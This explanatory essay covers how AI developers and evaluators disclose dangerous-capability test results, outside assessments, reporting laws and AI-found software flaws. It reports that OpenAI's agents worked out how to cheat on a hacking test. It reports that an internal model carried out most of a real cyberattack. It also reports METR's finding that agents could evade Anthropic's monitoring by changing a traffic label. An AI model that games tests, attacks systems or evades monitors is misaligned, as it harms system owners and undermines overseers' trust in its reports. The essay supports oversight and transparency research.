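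The European code of practice comes closest to covering what happened. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they are complying with the EU AI Act, and OpenAI has done so. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cyberattack involving the developer's model is five days, so a report would have been due by 25 July if OpenAI learned of its models' part on 20 July. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI sent one. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August.

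GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. OpenAI could also have argued that the Act's obligations did not cover that model, since they apply mainly to models that a developer puts on the European market. Developers often run their newest models internally, with fewer safeguards, for months before anyone can buy them. A reporting rule that applies only once a model is on sale will miss some of the models most likely to get out.

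## How results of dangerous-capability tests are published

Most dangerous-capability tests never reach anyone else's network. After a test, the developer or an outside evaluator has to decide how much of the result to publish. Publication shows attackers and defenders what a model can do, and lets outsiders check a developer's claim that the model is safe. It can also reveal test questions that evaluators want to reuse, or expose trade secrets.

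A dangerous-capability test has a score, a task, a method of drawing out the model's ability, and a transcript of what the model did. The tester can usually publish some of these without the others, much as the US biosecurity board wanted the bird flu papers to appear without their methods.

### What each part of a result gives away

| Part | What outsiders can check with it | What it could give away |
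|---|---|---|
| Score | How the model compares with others | Which model an attacker should use |
| Task | Whether the test resembles a real danger | Questions and answers that later models may learn |
| Method | Whether the testers tried hard enough | Ways to get more out of the model, or past its safeguards |
| Transcript | Whether the model really did what the score implies | Usable instructions, and details of the tester's systems |

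An attacker learns little from a score alone beyond the name of a good model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that GPT-5.5 finished a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had earlier reported the same result for Claude Mythos Preview. This was useful to criminals who couldn't get Mythos, since GPT-5.5 was on sale, but they could also have tried GPT-5.5 themselves. Staff who defend a hospital's network are less likely to have time for such experiments, so they probably gain more from the comparison.

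Publishing the exact task can ruin the test, because developers train their models on text from the internet and a later model may have seen the answers. Its score would then partly measure memory. A general description avoids most of this problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes AISI's simulated attack as 32 steps in nine milestones, which include exploring the network, stealing login details and finally copying data from a protected database, all of which are familiar to professional penetration testers.

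The method, which evaluators call elicitation, includes the prompts, the software tools, the amount of computing and any extra training. Some of these details are dangerous to publish. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator's training data and ways past safeguards could help somebody misuse the model if leaked. Other details are fairly harmless, such as how long the model had and whether its safeguards were on. Readers especially need to know about the safeguards, because a test with them on can make a model look safer than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

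Transcripts are the best evidence from a test and usually the most dangerous part to release. A transcript of a biology test might name specific pathogens, and one of a hacking test might amount to a set of instructions. But only a transcript, or something close to it, can show that the model earned its score. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked out how to cheat on their hacking test. If the scoring system had accepted the cheats, the score alone would have looked like a success. A tester can get some of the benefit of publishing transcripts, without the danger, by letting a trusted outsider read them and publish a judgement.

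### From silence to a full report

Outside evaluators usually test a model over the internet before its release. In an embedded assessment, they work inside the developer's offices, with much the same access to staff, systems and documents as an employee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe four levels of public disclosure for these assessments. At every level, they assume the developer gets the full findings before publication.

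| Level | What the public learns | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that the assessment took place | Everything |
| Statement | Which developer, for what purpose and on what dates | All the findings |
| Summary | Scope, main findings, the evaluators' access, limits and recommendations, perhaps with a rating | Most of the evidence |
| Detailed report | The above, with methods, specific findings and the evidence for them | Whatever the parties redact |

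A bare statement that testing took place could do more harm than publishing nothing if readers assume the developer passed. A summary is much better, but the evaluator and the developer may disagree about what to include. For example, a developer may want to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt, even though it exposed a serious weakness. Ratings are easy to compare across companies if the assessments were similar in scope.

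The public can't learn more than the evaluator did, and evaluators sometimes learn very little. Charnock and colleagues' paper on external access distinguishes three levels of information that a developer might give evaluators about its own tests. At the minimal level, the developer makes simple assertions. For example, OpenAI confirmed to the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. At the substantial level, the developer also explains its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the comprehensive level, the evaluator can read the full internal reports and transcripts.

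External evaluators often have little time to test a model. Those who tested two Claude models released in 2025 had about a week with each. Under the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators are testing the wrong version.

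Short tests are a bigger problem when the model fails them. One success shows that a model can do something dangerous, even if the testers were rushed, but a failure may only mean that they ran out of time, used poor prompts or gave the model too little computing power. So a developer that claims a model is below a danger threshold should publish more about its methods than one that admits the model is above it. But a developer gains from a reassuring result and has little reason to publicize the test's weaknesses.

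### AISI's reports on Mythos Preview

AISI built a simulated company network and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

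Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 successes with about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the two results don't establish that the newer version was better at this attack. The newer version also finished AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, so this is stronger evidence of improvement.

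A reader can do this calculation because AISI published the number of attempts and successes. It also published how much computing each attempt was allowed, up to 100 million tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving at that limit, so its scores probably understate what it could do with more. An attacker could learn from this that spending more on computing improves results, but most people who use these models for long tasks would find that out anyway.

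AISI also explained how its simulation differed from a real company. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It also qualified the earlier version's failure on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

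Outsiders still have to trust AISI's results, because few of them could use Mythos and rerunning the test would also require AISI's simulated network. But AISI is a government body that doesn't sell AI models, and it had tested competing models in the same simulation, so its results are useful to people who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered the public evidence on this question. It noted the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. Both sides would have had little evidence without published scores for the two models.

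### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to make a new weapon. Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

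Anthropic's judgement of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold gives an attacker almost no information about how to make a weapon. It also gives readers less information than a score would, because Anthropic defines the thresholds, runs the tests and makes the judgement. Readers can check only whether the published evidence supports the conclusion.

Outside reviewers examined Anthropic's assessment of a later model in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. They agreed that the model probably had not reached CB-2, but found the evidence thin. Much of it came from experts who tried to use the model for chemical or biological weapons work and judged its help inadequate. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three assessed its help with chemical weapons.

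The reviewers also thought one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, might have underestimated the model. Anthropic let the model use one million tokens and run tools for two hours, while human participants could spend two to three hours. The reviewers valued the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times more resources. At those prices, however, the gap is about 6 to 15 times, before counting the graphics processor that the model could use. Money is a crude way to compare a person with a model, but the objection is reasonable, since models often do better on hard tasks with a larger budget. The reviewers could raise it only because Anthropic published more than the score.

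The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of the finding, although it had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to test for other dangers. Secrecy is easiest to defend in chemical and biological work, but even there a few vetted specialists should be able to see the private evidence. The reviewers suggested that these specialists could publish their conclusions without the hazardous details.

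Anthropic publishes its results at several lengths. Its Transparency Hub has a short summary for each model, which Anthropic (2026) describes as condensing the full technical assessments. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is much longer, names the hacking tests the company used, and links to a redacted risk report from August. This is sensible because a customer choosing a model and a specialist checking a threshold need different amounts of detail. But all of these documents come from Anthropic, so the longer ones give readers more evidence, not independent evidence.

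### Senator Warner's remark

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". An official later qualified the remark.

The claim sounds far more alarming than AISI's result, but it is much harder to judge because no report of the test is known to be public. Readers can't tell how many systems the claim covers, whether they were the real ones or copies, or how much people helped. The model's starting point also matters a great deal. Mythos had access to the network from the beginning in AISI's simulation, and a model that starts inside a classified system has already got past the main protection, usually the lack of an internet connection.

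Even without these details, a foreign intelligence service might conclude from the remark that American systems are weaker than it had assumed, or that a similar model would be worth building or stealing. The public benefit was that voters and other members of Congress heard that the government might need to spend more on defence, though they couldn't tell how much more or on what.

Officials also had no good way to correct the impression, because explaining exactly what Mythos had and had not done would reveal which systems had held up. If they said nothing, people would take the dramatic version as true. An agency that expects a secret result to come out can prepare a short statement giving the type of test and its main limits. The congressional intelligence committees can ask for the classified details, so that somebody outside the agencies can check the claim.

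### Who controls an outside evaluator's report

An embedded evaluator sees trade secrets and security weaknesses, so developers usually want a contract that limits what the evaluator can publish. Most such contracts would let the developer read a draft before publication. This helps both sides, because the developer can correct factual errors and fix a weakness before attackers read about it. But if the review has no deadline, the developer could delay an embarrassing report until interest in it has faded.

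The right to redact is more contentious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers should be able to remove information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. But an unfavourable finding about security is nearly always security-sensitive too. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments therefore recommends that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

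METR has recently published results under two different arrangements. In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. METR and Redwood Research explained how much the redactions mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, did not need the companies' approval. But it left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so its readers were less able to tell where something was missing.

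The *Frontier Risk Report* also includes findings from a trial at Anthropic in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how the company monitors its AI agents. METR found several that Anthropic hadn't known about, including a way for agents to avoid monitoring by changing a label on their traffic. Publishing a weakness like this is fairly safe once the company has fixed it, and lets other developers check whether they have made the same mistake.

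Some contracts may include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learns that the assessment took place. Such a clause could persuade a nervous company to take part, but it may protect the company less than it expects, because readers will wonder why the findings are missing. In an invented example, 20 of 100 assessments have bad findings. Developers block 16 of those, and they also block 8 of the 80 good ones for ordinary reasons of secrecy. Two-thirds of the blocked assessments are then bad, so a reader who sees only a statement that an assessment took place should assume the findings were bad. Potential victims would still not learn what the problem was, which matters more to them than knowing that there was one.

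A contract also has to protect the evaluator. Without a promise that the developer won't sue over good-faith testing, evaluators may avoid the most revealing tests. They may also soften their findings if they hope for more work or a job from the company. Banking and nuclear regulators use cooling-off periods to deal with this conflict of interest. Strict versions would be hard to apply in AI, where few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked for a developer.

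Developers also have a legitimate fear that board minutes or incident reports they share with an evaluator may become available to someone suing them. That fear is probably stronger since California sued OpenAI in November, based partly on what the company had disclosed. The contract can require the evaluator to tell the developer about a legal demand for them and to seek confidential treatment, but it can't override a court order.

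### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice contain both publication rules and a separate duty to report incidents. The publication rules apply even if nothing has gone wrong.

| Rule | What the developer must publish | What it may withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Trade secrets, and details whose release would endanger the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law |
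| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same | Broadly the same |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of its safety framework and of its report on each model, where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would make safeguards less effective |

A safety framework is a developer's general policy for finding and controlling severe risks. SB 53's main duties to publish a framework and report test results apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

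California has the better rule on redaction. A developer that redacts information must describe the kind of information and the reason for removing it, as far as it safely can, and must keep the original for five years. The law therefore requires developers to disclose that something is missing, a disclosure that evaluators otherwise have to negotiate. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

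The EU code gives regulators more information. Developers that sign it give the EU's AI Office unredacted versions of their frameworks and model reports, while the public gets only a high-level description. The model reports must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection keeps developers from picking flattering examples. Five samples won't reveal a rare problem, but they may be enough to show that a model misunderstood the task or recognised that it was being tested.

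California officials don't automatically receive unredacted reports. They do receive summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that developers use internally. These summaries fill a gap in the published reports, which developers have to produce only when they release a model.

None of these rules specifies how much detail a summary needs. A developer could probably comply with a few careful paragraphs that omit the number of attempts or the computing budget, the details that made it possible to criticise AISI's results and Anthropic's RNA test. Regulators could improve the summaries considerably by asking for those two numbers and whether the safeguards were on, since this information would not help an attacker much.

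The frameworks have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. California's SB 53 may encourage such vague wording, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, and violations are harder to establish when the commitments are vague. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of a material change.

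Independent audits could show whether a company does what it has published. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to check their compliance, according to the paper on embedded assessments. But a company can pass an audit by keeping a weak promise, so audits will be much more useful if the frameworks become more specific.

### When the result is a real software flaw

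Some tests use real software, in which the model may find a previously unknown flaw. AI developers handle these flaws through coordinated disclosure, as human researchers do, and set a deadline so that software makers don't put off the repair indefinitely.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, has the best-known schedule for disclosing software flaws. It gives the maker 90 days to release a patch, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker meets the 90-day deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Since July 2025 the team has also announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires, within about a week of reporting a flaw. This is much like disclosing that an assessment took place but not its findings. Users know that a patch should be coming, while attackers learn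 very little.

Anthropic's normal deadline has also been 90 days, but it will cut this to 30 for serious flaws from January 2027. The argument for the change is that AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Harvard researchers estimated in 2017 that the chance of this was at least 15% a year. At 15%, the chance is about 4% in 90 days and 1% in 30, so a shorter deadline gains little. If AI tools raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 90%, the chances would be about 43% and 17%. Leaving a known flaw unpatched for three months becomes more dangerous as AI models become more capable and widely available.

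That argument works only if software makers can fix flaws before the deadline. If a deadline expires without a patch, every attacker can learn about the flaw at once from the published details. Suppose a small project can fix five serious flaws a month and receives 20 reports on the same day. Five flaws will still be open when a 90-day deadline expires, or 15 if the deadline is 30 days. Strict enforcement would then do more damage than the delay it was meant to prevent.

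Large companies can hire more people, but the volunteers who maintain much open-source software have to read each report, confirm the flaw is real, write a patch and make sure it breaks nothing else. Bad reports take up their time too. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used on an enormous number of devices, stopped paying for reports of flaws after receiving too many worthless ones written by AI.

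A developer whose model finds flaws can take over part of this work. The developer can confirm each flaw before reporting it, send the most serious ones first, include a tested patch and agree on a pace the maintainers can manage. It can also extend a deadline when they are close to finishing. These steps delay the developer's publicity, since it can't publicize the details of flaws that haven't been fixed.

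A developer that withholds its report on a flaw can still publish a hash of it, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but once the report is public, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the file hasn't changed. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it published hashes for some of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic can later use them to prove that it had those reports on that date. Until the reports come out, though, readers have to take the company's word that the flaws are real and as serious as it claims.
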